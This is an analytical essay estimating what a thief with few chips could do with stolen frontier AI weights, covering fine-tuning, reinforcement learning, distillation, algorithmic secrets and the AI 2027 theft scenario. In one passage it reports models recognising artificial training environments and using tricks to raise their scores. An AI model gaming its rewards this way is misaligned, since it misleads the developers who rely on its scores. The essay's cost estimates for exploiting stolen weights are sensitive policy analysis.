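| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 16 H100s | $1,100 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 24 H100s | $1,700 |
| Example model | 8 trillion | 4 TB | 56 H100s | $4,000 |

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July 2026, eight days after it stopped taking subscribers. Publishing weights lets a company short of chips reach people it can't serve itself, because others can run the model on their own hardware. Universities, governments and medium-sized companies can afford 24 H100s, but few hobbyists can.

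Small users benefit from open-weight models mainly through hosting companies, which have chips and are free to use the weights. Engineers have also adapted the models to new hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes how open-weight models in China had begun to run on chips from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and Cambricon.

A thief with a secret copy gets none of this help. No reputable host would knowingly run stolen weights, and asking outside engineers to improve the software would reveal the theft. The success of open-weight models among people without hardware is therefore a better guide to what might follow a public leak than to what a small thief could do alone. If someone posted a frontier model online, a host in a country beyond the developer's legal reach could sell access to it by the token. A criminal group with no chips could then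 use it without renting a cluster.

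## Can a thief with few chips improve the model or train its successor?

The criminals and small states in the earlier examples use a stolen model as its developer left it. A thief may also want to change the model, perhaps to teach it a language it handles badly, make it better at one kind of work or build something stronger from it. These projects can cost anywhere from $50 to several billion dollars.

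### Small changes

The cheapest ways to improve a model are to give it better instructions and build better tools around it, neither of which requires training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on unpublished training methods (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), groups these with fine-tuning as methods cheap and simple enough that a small team, or even one person, could use them to strengthen a published model.

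Suppose a small state has 10,000 examples of the work it wants done, each 2,000 tokens long. That makes 20 million tokens, and the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter gives:

6 × 200 billion × 20 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

At 40% utilisation, the thief's hundred H100s would finish in ten minutes, for about $50 in rent. Even 4 billion tokens would take only 33 hours and cost about $10,000.

Memory is a bigger problem than time. Training every weight again would take 128 terabytes (16 bytes per parameter), the combined memory of 1,600 H100s. Engineers reduce the memory needed with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which they freeze the original weights and train only a small set of new ones added beside them. A hundred chips could hold both the frozen model, which takes 4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, and the 160 gigabytes needed to train ten billion new parameters.

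Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model a format, a vocabulary or the contents of a set of documents. It can also make a weak model much better at reasoning if the examples come from a stronger one. But a thief who has just stolen a frontier model will have trouble finding a stronger model to produce those examples.

### Reinforcement learning

To do better than the examples it was trained on, a model has to practise on problems through reinforcement learning. Generating the attempts accounts for much of the cost. Making 16 attempts at each of 100,000 programming problems, with 50,000 tokens per attempt, would require 80 billion tokens. At 20,000 output tokens a second, the cluster would take 46 days to generate them, at a cost of about $330,000.

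A patient group could do this and might end up with a model that is noticeably better at one skill. But the cluster could do nothing else in the meantime, and someone would have to collect 100,000 problems whose answers a program can check.

The clearest public example of further training on a much larger scale is Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool. In March 2026 it released a model called Composer 2, and users soon noticed references to Moonshot's Kimi. As eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports, Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at the company, said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. (A product built on stolen weights might give itself away just as easily.)

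The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used this compute. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of text, most of it code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in an environment that closely imitated its product. The engineers had to keep watching for unwanted behaviour, and sometimes added new rewards to correct it. At one point, for example, the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments.

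At 20% utilisation, the thief's hundred H100s would need nearly 30 years to match the training Cursor added to K2.5. Finishing in two months would take about 17,000 H100s. These estimates assume that Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, which would have taken roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that Cursor added three times as much. Robinson may have been counting money rather than FLOP, but even a much smaller amount of computation would be far too much for a hundred chips.

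A thief without enough chips for this could let the stolen model try each task many times and keep the best answer, but Cursor's results suggest that this wouldn't bring the same benefit. During training, both the average attempt and the best of several attempts improved, so the model was apparently learning to solve problems that it had previously failed however often it tried. Some researchers argue instead that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, in which case many attempts would be a fair replacement. Cursor's results come from one company's programming tasks and may not hold elsewhere.

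Cursor also had help that a thief could not easily get. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used K2.5 under a commercial agreement through Fireworks, a company that hosts models and runs reinforcement learning for customers. A Fireworks engineer spent months working on the infrastructure at Cursor, according to Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In the same interview, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, described models that recognise an artificial environment and try tricks to get a higher score. An inexperienced team could easily mistake the higher scores for progress.

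### How much did the borrowed base save?

Cursor saved about a quarter of the compute for Composer 2 by starting from K2.5. It also avoided whatever compute Moonshot had used for experiments beforehand, which that figure probably doesn't include.

Cursor built its next version, Composer 2.5, on the same K2.5 file, and The Decoder reports that 85% of the compute went into Cursor's own further training. The base therefore saved only 15%, a smaller share than for the previous version. If the percentages for the two versions measure the same thing, Cursor nearly doubled its own training, from about three times the compute of the base to almost six times. The score on one public test of programming in several languages rose from 73.7% to 79.8%, though Cursor had also improved its methods.

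Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train its next model from scratch. The model is significantly larger and uses ten times as much total compute. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), so Cursor no longer has to economise on chips. Starting from K2.5 again would have saved only about 1.5% of the compute, and Cursor would have had to keep the size and architecture that Moonshot chose.

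In the same way, stolen weights would matter less as the thief's goals grew. The compute used to train them accounts for nearly all the compute behind a lightly adapted model, but only a small part of what a much more ambitious model needs.

Moonshot's experience is more encouraging for a state short of chips. In late October, three months after it had to turn away subscribers, the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of model ability, with especially large gains on tasks requiring repeated coding and debugging. Evidently, a developer with too few chips to serve the public can still have enough to improve an existing model considerably. But Moonshot is far larger than the thief in these examples, and its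 engineers had trained K3 themselves.

### The cost of a successor

A thief needs a new training run to build a next-generation model. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a model one year ahead of the example would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A thief with 100 H100s would need about 240 years to finish that run, and a state with 100,000 would need 87 days.

Final training runs used 10–23% of research compute at the companies Denain and Wu examined. If the same were true of the successor, the whole research effort would need roughly four to ten times as much compute as the final run, and would occupy all 100,000 chips for between one and two and a half years. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments, while analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimated that the company had spent well over $500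 million on hardware.

| Job for the thief | Time on 100 H100s | Rent at late 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 20 million tokens | 10 minutes | $50 |
| Fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens | 33 hours | $10,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on 100,000 problems, writing only | 46 days | $330,000 |
| As much further training as Cursor gave Composer 2 | Nearly 30 years | $75 million |
| Final run for a successor | 240 years | $600 million |
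| Final run and experiments | 1,000–2,400 years | $2.7–6 billion |

A thief could skip some of the experiments, because the weight file reveals much of the architecture. The thief also wouldn't need to test designs that the leading company rejected, if they knew which ones those were. But the file contains only the choices the company kept. It doesn't show why they worked better than the alternatives, or whether they still would in a model five times as expensive.

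Companies that follow the leading developers still need to run many experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares spending at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can study the leaders' published work and products. Both spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. They had no stolen weights, so a thief might do better, but their spending suggests that a developer who knows what the leaders have achieved still has most of the work to do.

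There is one more possible saving, which is to have the stolen model do part of the research itself.

### Learning from a stronger model

A thief can also use the stolen model as a teacher to train a second model, the student, in a process called distillation. The student is usually smaller, so it runs on fewer chips.

In the original form of the method, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, as well as from the words it chooses. Suppose a text reads "Take the tablets with" and the teacher gives "food" a probability of 60%, "water" 35% and "gravel" almost zero. Someone who buys the teacher's answers through an API usually sees only "food". A student that gets all three numbers learns more from each token, because it also learns that "water" was likely and "gravel" was not.

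Holding the weights has other advantages over buying outputs. The developer can't close the thief's accounts, hide the model's reasoning or deliberately make the answers worse. The thief can also use a model that was never on sale. And a student can learn from text that already exists, because the teacher only needs to read it and report its probabilities at every token. Having the example model read a trillion tokens takes:

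2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

At 40% utilisation, this would take 116 days on the hundred H100s. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on the same text would take another 52 days. A small state could have a model that fits on a single chip in less than six months, for about $1.2 million. Someone with only API access could hardly do this, because the developer would have to provide probabilities for a trillion tokens.

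However, the buyer has one advantage over the thief, because the model's developer supplies the chips that generate the answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. The thief's cluster would need 58 days and about $410,000 to produce as many. Buying them would cost $250,000 at the $2.50 per million output tokens that Cursor charges for Composer 2.5, although Anthropic and OpenAI charge several times more. A developer with very few chips might therefore reasonably prefer to buy a strong model's answers rather than steal the model and generate them itself.

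### What the American agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. DeepSeek had apparently used Claude partly to grade answers, which is the scoring step in reinforcement learning.

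In September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation went further in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu AI) have extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

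The agencies also say that distillation made development much faster and cheaper, but they don't say by how much. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired through distillation. They don't publish the evidence behind the allegations. Their list of source models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 is also puzzling, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1. Those models could have helped with later updates, but not with the version of R1 that surprised the industry in January 2025.

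Beijing rejected the accusations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

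In its reply, the commerce ministry defends the practice more than it denies it, and the dispute over whether the companies broke the rules doesn't show how much they gained. When American officials first made similar claims about K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Just Security favours sanctions against the companies but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign improved a model.

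The amounts of data are also small compared with what training requires. If the companies extracted 10,000 tokens in each of the exchanges Anthropic counted, the total of 160 billion would be about a third of one percent of the text used to train the example model. Good examples improve a model far more per token than ordinary web pages do, but the companies still had to get the other 99% of their training data elsewhere, and they needed chips to train on it.

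### Can distillation close a tenfold gap?

In April, Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute distillation can replace. This matters because Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several smaller Qwen models from Alibaba. The table adds each model's total size to the results Epoch AI reports.

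| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | General mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
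| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student needs about a twentieth of R1's memory and scores 3 to 9 points lower. The smallest keeps most of R1's ability on the easier mathematics but little of it in science, where guessing among four options would score 25%.

DeepSeek did this with around 4 billion tokens, which the thief's cluster could generate in a little over two days. Epoch AI describes the experiment as distillation in the strict sense, with access to the teacher's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on 800,000 written examples. If the paper is right, someone who bought R1's answers without having its weights could have got the same results, so holding the weights adds less for this purpose than the theory suggests.

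Ordinary training would have needed several times as much compute as distillation to reach the same scores on the science test, and hundreds of times as much or more on general mathematics. Epoch AI distrusts such a wide spread and looked for evidence from more kinds of task. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this evidence that distillation may cut the compute needed by several times across a broad range of abilities.

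It doubts this is enough to offset a tenfold disadvantage. Small students lose too much, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth. Students also tend to do better on popular tests than in general use. Leading developers can keep their best models to themselves. And learning to reason across many kinds of tasks usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to supply the computing power for.

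Stolen weights remove one of these obstacles, since the thief can learn from a model that nobody else may use, but the thief would still need reinforcement learning. A large state with a tenth of its rival's compute would therefore have one frontier model immediately, and could use it to train models for everyday work that need less compute to run. The same chips could serve more than six times as many tokens with a model that has 30 billion active parameters as with one that has 200 billion. To stay at the frontier afterwards, the state would still have to steal again or train on a scale that its compute doesn't allow.

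Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took this argument further and said that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead of us". That seems too strong. A developer with enough compute left can train a student model further after it has caught up, and Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake.

### Weights or algorithmic secrets?

A spy inside a leading developer might also look for algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide these secrets, which they call insights, into methods for the main training run, for improving a model afterwards and for running it efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

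A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model, whereas a better training method can improve every model the thief trains from then on. The researchers therefore consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. They give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. Someone who had stolen this method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

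Secrets are also much easier to carry than weights. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) estimated that a thief would have to get out about 2 terabytes of data a month to steal weights. For secrets, Dean counted a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes of new information, which is 1 kilobyte, or fewer than 200 words. Dean described this as about a million times less, but the figures differ by a factor of two billion. Dean thought around 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to such information and could probably reproduce it from memory.

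Many secrets probably take up more than a kilobyte. Some training systems have tens of thousands of lines of code, and a month's newest results may mean little to someone who hasn't seen the previous year's. But even 50,000 lines of code take up only a few megabytes, so the secrets are still far easier to smuggle out than the weights.

Some secrets help a thief with few chips more than others. A method that halves the compute needed for training lets any cluster do twice as much training. For a state that pays $2.6 billion a year for 100,000 H100s, the method is worth up to 100,000 more chips. For the thief in these examples, with 100 chips, it is worth 100 more, or about $2.6 million a year, and the time to train the example model falls only from 48 years to 24. Stolen weights, by contrast, save either thief the same 42 million chip-hours.

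In principle, enough secrets could make up for the missing chips. At a threefold gain per year, three years of progress would cut those 48 years to less than two, provided the thief solved the memory problem. A real thief would gain less, because much of the progress is already public. Some discoveries also help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which brings larger savings in computing power as training runs grow.

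Methods for running models are more useful to someone with a small cluster. If a developer's private serving software produced twice as many tokens per chip as the free alternatives, stealing it would let a thief who can run a thousand agents run two thousand. Methods for improving a finished model with little compute are also more useful, because a small team could apply them to stolen weights or to an open-weight model.

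A small state that could steal only the weights or the training secrets would still gain more from the weights. A large state with 100,000 chips and good engineers might prefer the secrets, since it already has capable models and would benefit from the secrets each time it trained a new one. A thief without the chips to use a training secret could also sell it to someone who has them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

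## Can the stolen model do research that makes up for missing chips?

A thief who can't steal a rival's training methods could use the stolen model to look for new ones. If that doubled the usual pace of progress, the compute needed for training would halve every four months instead of every eight. After about 13 months, the thief could train a model with a tenth of the chips it would have needed at the start.

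Of all the uses of stolen weights, AI research comes closest to making up for missing chips, and Banerjee lists faster AI research among the motives for theft. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario, estimates that stealing the leading model of early 2026 would make China's AI research nearly 50% faster. But the developer has the same model and more chips to run it on. Testing the model's ideas also takes chips.

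### How much AI research do models do now?

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) rightly puts "leads" in quotation marks in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, since people still supervised the work and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Anthropic's publication also measures how well the company oversees AI agents and how it divides its compute.

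Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research institute, writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that Anthropic measured the automation of its model research by sorting the work into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time it takes and rating how far AI had taken it over. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks Claude leads.

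Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's AI agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers put in. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A thief would get the intern's abilities with the weights, but would have to find people to direct it.

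More activity doesn't always bring faster progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

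Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers.

The 80% may be too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that experiment compute probably grew as well. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This matters to a thief, who would get the model's research ability with the weights but not the extra chips.

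Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If experiment compute stayed the same, doubling software progress would take 3.5 times as much labour. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall AI progress. The forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, implies they would have to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic suggested that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which Greenblatt considers far too pessimistic.

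Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says she thinks METR's findings show that the company already has. Her simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. On that view, a leading model stolen today could help a thief's research far more than one stolen a year ago.

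### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity function. Let K be experiment compute and L research labour, whether people or AI models supply it. With equal weights, research output R is:

R = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimizes costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In this example, the leading developer has K = L = 1, which gives R = 1, and the thief has a tenth as much experiment compute.

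At an elasticity of 0.5, the function simplifies to:

R = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L)

With K = 0.1, the first term in the brackets is 10. More labour shrinks only the second term, so output can approach 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 but never pass it. This limit exists because the thief can't test ideas as fast as the extra labour produces them.

At an elasticity of 2, it becomes:

R = (½√K + ½√L)²

With 100 times the leader's labour, the thief's output is (0.16 + 5)², or about 27 times the leader's. In this case, good researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them carefully, keep them small and learn more from each.

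| Thief's research labour (leader = 1) | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 0.2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The result also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. At an elasticity of 1, a thief with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute needs ten times its labour to match its output if the weights are equal, but only 6.6 times with Greenblatt's weights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70% of American spending on research and development. At that weight, 2.7 times the labour would be enough. But the 70% covers research of every kind, and AI research probably depends more on equipment than most.

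### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Then they looked at how much more compute per employee the companies used as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

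Their answer depends on what counts as an input. If research needs a certain amount of calculation, they estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. If it needs experiments on models close to frontier size, the estimate is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

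The same data can give both results. Suppose the price of calculation falls tenfold while the largest models take 100 times as much of it to train. An experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size then costs ten times as much, even though each calculation is cheaper. If a company now spends more of its budget on compute, it might be replacing staff with cheaper calculation, or it might be paying more for experiments it can't do without.

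We can't tell from the data which reading is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also had just one report of how a company divided its compute, from OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The companies in Denain and Wu's comparison spent three to nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. But Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed over the decade, the estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

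The estimate for raw calculation is also fragile. It dropped to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make compute and researchers weak complements.

A single elasticity probably doesn't fit all AI research. Someone who wants to make a stolen model run faster can test each change in minutes on the chips that run it. LMSYS more than doubled the output of its H20s this way, and a model that can write expert code could do much of the same work. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the time to train language models by 1%. But a new design for a successor may work well in a small model and fail in a large one, so the thief needs big experiments to test it. I therefore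 expect a stolen model to be good at getting more out of existing chips, but much worse at replacing the chips needed to develop its successor.

### The tasks that still need people

Tadepalli's paper on the intelligence explosion examines another bottleneck, the research tasks that AI can't yet do. It leaves out experiment compute and assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Comparable models use 0.5 to 0.67. These values rest largely on evidence about how machinery replaces labour across whole economies, which may be a poor guide to an AI laboratory.

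In this model, unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most:

(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. With σ = 0.61 and a share of 26%, the limit is about 2.2. It rises to 5.9 if AI can do half of the tasks and to about 370 if it can do 90%. Claude's 26% is only a rough stand-in for the share here, since leading a task under supervision differs from being able to do it alone.

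The limit is a multiple of what the thief's existing researchers can produce. A small state with 20 capable AI researchers could get the output of at most 43, however many copies of the model it ran, and a criminal group with no researchers would gain nothing.

Tadepalli also asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people. That would require AI to take over new tasks fast enough and to need less and less compute for the tasks it already does. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. On central estimates, each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the acceleration.

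Neither condition depends on how many chips someone has, so in principle a thief with few chips could set off the same acceleration as the leader. But the thief's acceleration would start later and more slowly, and this result holds only if a lack of experiments doesn't stop the acceleration first.

### AI researchers need chips too

In the table of elasticities, the thief had up to 100 times the leader's research labour. But copies of a model need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats inference compute and experiment compute as separate bottlenecks, and a thief with few chips has to divide them between running the model and running experiments.

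Suppose AI does all the research, and both sides use the same model and divide their chips in the same way. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips then has a tenth of its experiments and a tenth of its labour. With K = L = 0.1, the function gives R = 0.1 at every elasticity, so the thief works at a tenth of the leader's pace whether experiments and labour are substitutes or complements. Similarly, The Decoder reports that compute is the only limit on the pace of progress in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement.

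Including human researchers makes this result less stark. Suppose the leader's agents do three days of work for each day its human staff work, as at OpenAI, and that a day of either is worth the same. Suppose also that a state has as many human researchers as the leader, a tenth of the chips and no useful model of its own. Its labour is a quarter of the leader's before the theft and about a third afterwards. At elasticities between 0.5 and 2, its research output rises from 14–17% of the leader's to 15–20%, so the theft makes its research 7–18% faster.

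If the leader's agents did ten days of work for each human day instead of three, the theft would help the state much more, making its research about 40% faster at an elasticity of 1. But the state would work at only 13% of the leader's pace, down from 18% when the agents did three days' work. As AI takes over more of the research, a stolen model speeds up the thief's research more, but the thief's staff make up for less of the difference in chips.

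A state can improve these odds by moving chips from public AI services like Moonshot's and DeepSeek's to research.

The thief with a hundred H100s would have far too little compute for this research. The example model takes up at least 56 of them, leaving at most 44 for experiments. In a year, at 40% utilisation, those 44 could do about 1% as much calculation as the example model's final training run took. If the model's developer divided its compute like the companies Denain and Wu examined, the thief would have roughly a thousandth to a three-hundredth of the developer's experiment compute.

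### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes such a theft. It follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that leads the world in AI, and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute by mid-2026, equivalent to 3 million H100s, and DeepCent is around six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese government begins merging the country's AI companies into one project, which soon controls almost half of China's AI compute.

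China's intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, so China's leaders have to choose between taking the current model, Agent-1, and waiting for a better one while OpenBrain improves its security. They wait, and in February 2027 they take Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments and has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain notices the transfer but fails to stop it. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has moved much of its compute to a well-protected site.

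DeepCent struggles at first to run Agent-2 on a mixture of older and weaker chips. But Agent-2 is good at fixing this sort of problem, and within about a month DeepCent uses its hardware almost as efficiently as American companies use theirs.

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which more efficient algorithms do not make up for China's shortage of chips. By August 2027, China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. DeepCent has trained the stolen model, Agent-2, further but progresses half as fast as OpenBrain, "mainly due to the compute deficit". DeepCent's AI makes research ten times as fast as it would be with people alone, while OpenBrain's makes it 25 times as fast. DeepCent is only two months behind, but in two months OpenBrain makes about as much algorithmic progress as people alone would make in four years.

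When two sides run similar models on all their chips, the constant-elasticity function implies that a side with half the compute progresses half as fast. The scenario also assumes that labour alone soon brings diminishing returns. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast, but its algorithmic progress only quadruples. Later, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and thinking 50 times as fast, speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because OpenBrain lacks the compute for more experiments. These multipliers are the forecasters' guesses. Someone who assumed an elasticity of 2 would write a scenario in which the theft might let China overtake.

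### Would China steal only once?

In the story, OpenBrain responds to the theft by closing most of the fast connections out of its data centres. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and copying it out would now take more than three months. American intelligence expects to notice preparations for another theft. China still has a spy in the company until August, but gets only algorithmic secrets from that source.

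A reader of the scenario later called this naive, since China already had people inside the company and could train its own models on OpenBrain's outputs. One of the scenario's writers conceded that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The scenario left it out because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft much harder and slower, and because China was only two or three months behind, so a second copy seemed hardly worth stealing.

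Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the scenario before its release, at first attributed the single theft to limits on uploads. He has since become less confident in those limits, because developers began to favour smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves might compress the weights further than he had thought. He now guesses that China would have stolen the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training, and probably the full weights too. He also noted that OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027, so even two thefts would cover most of them. An operation lasting months can happen only a few times before the story ends.

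A second theft would give DeepCent a better model for its research without adding any chips. At best, DeepCent would return to the pace its share of compute allows.

### How the scenario compares with 2026

Several of the scenario's assumptions for 2026 have held up well.

| Assumption | In *AI 2027* | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world AI compute | 12% | About 10%, without chips rented abroad |
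| AI compute inside China, in H100s | 3 million | About 1.8 million |
| Speed of algorithmic progress with AI | 1.5 times in early 2026, 2–3 times by January 2027 | Perhaps 2–2.6 times at Anthropic |
| Leading developer's security on RAND's scale | Second level in early 2026, third by the middle of the year | Reportedly at or below the third |
| Control of China's AI chips | One project has almost half | Companies compete for them |

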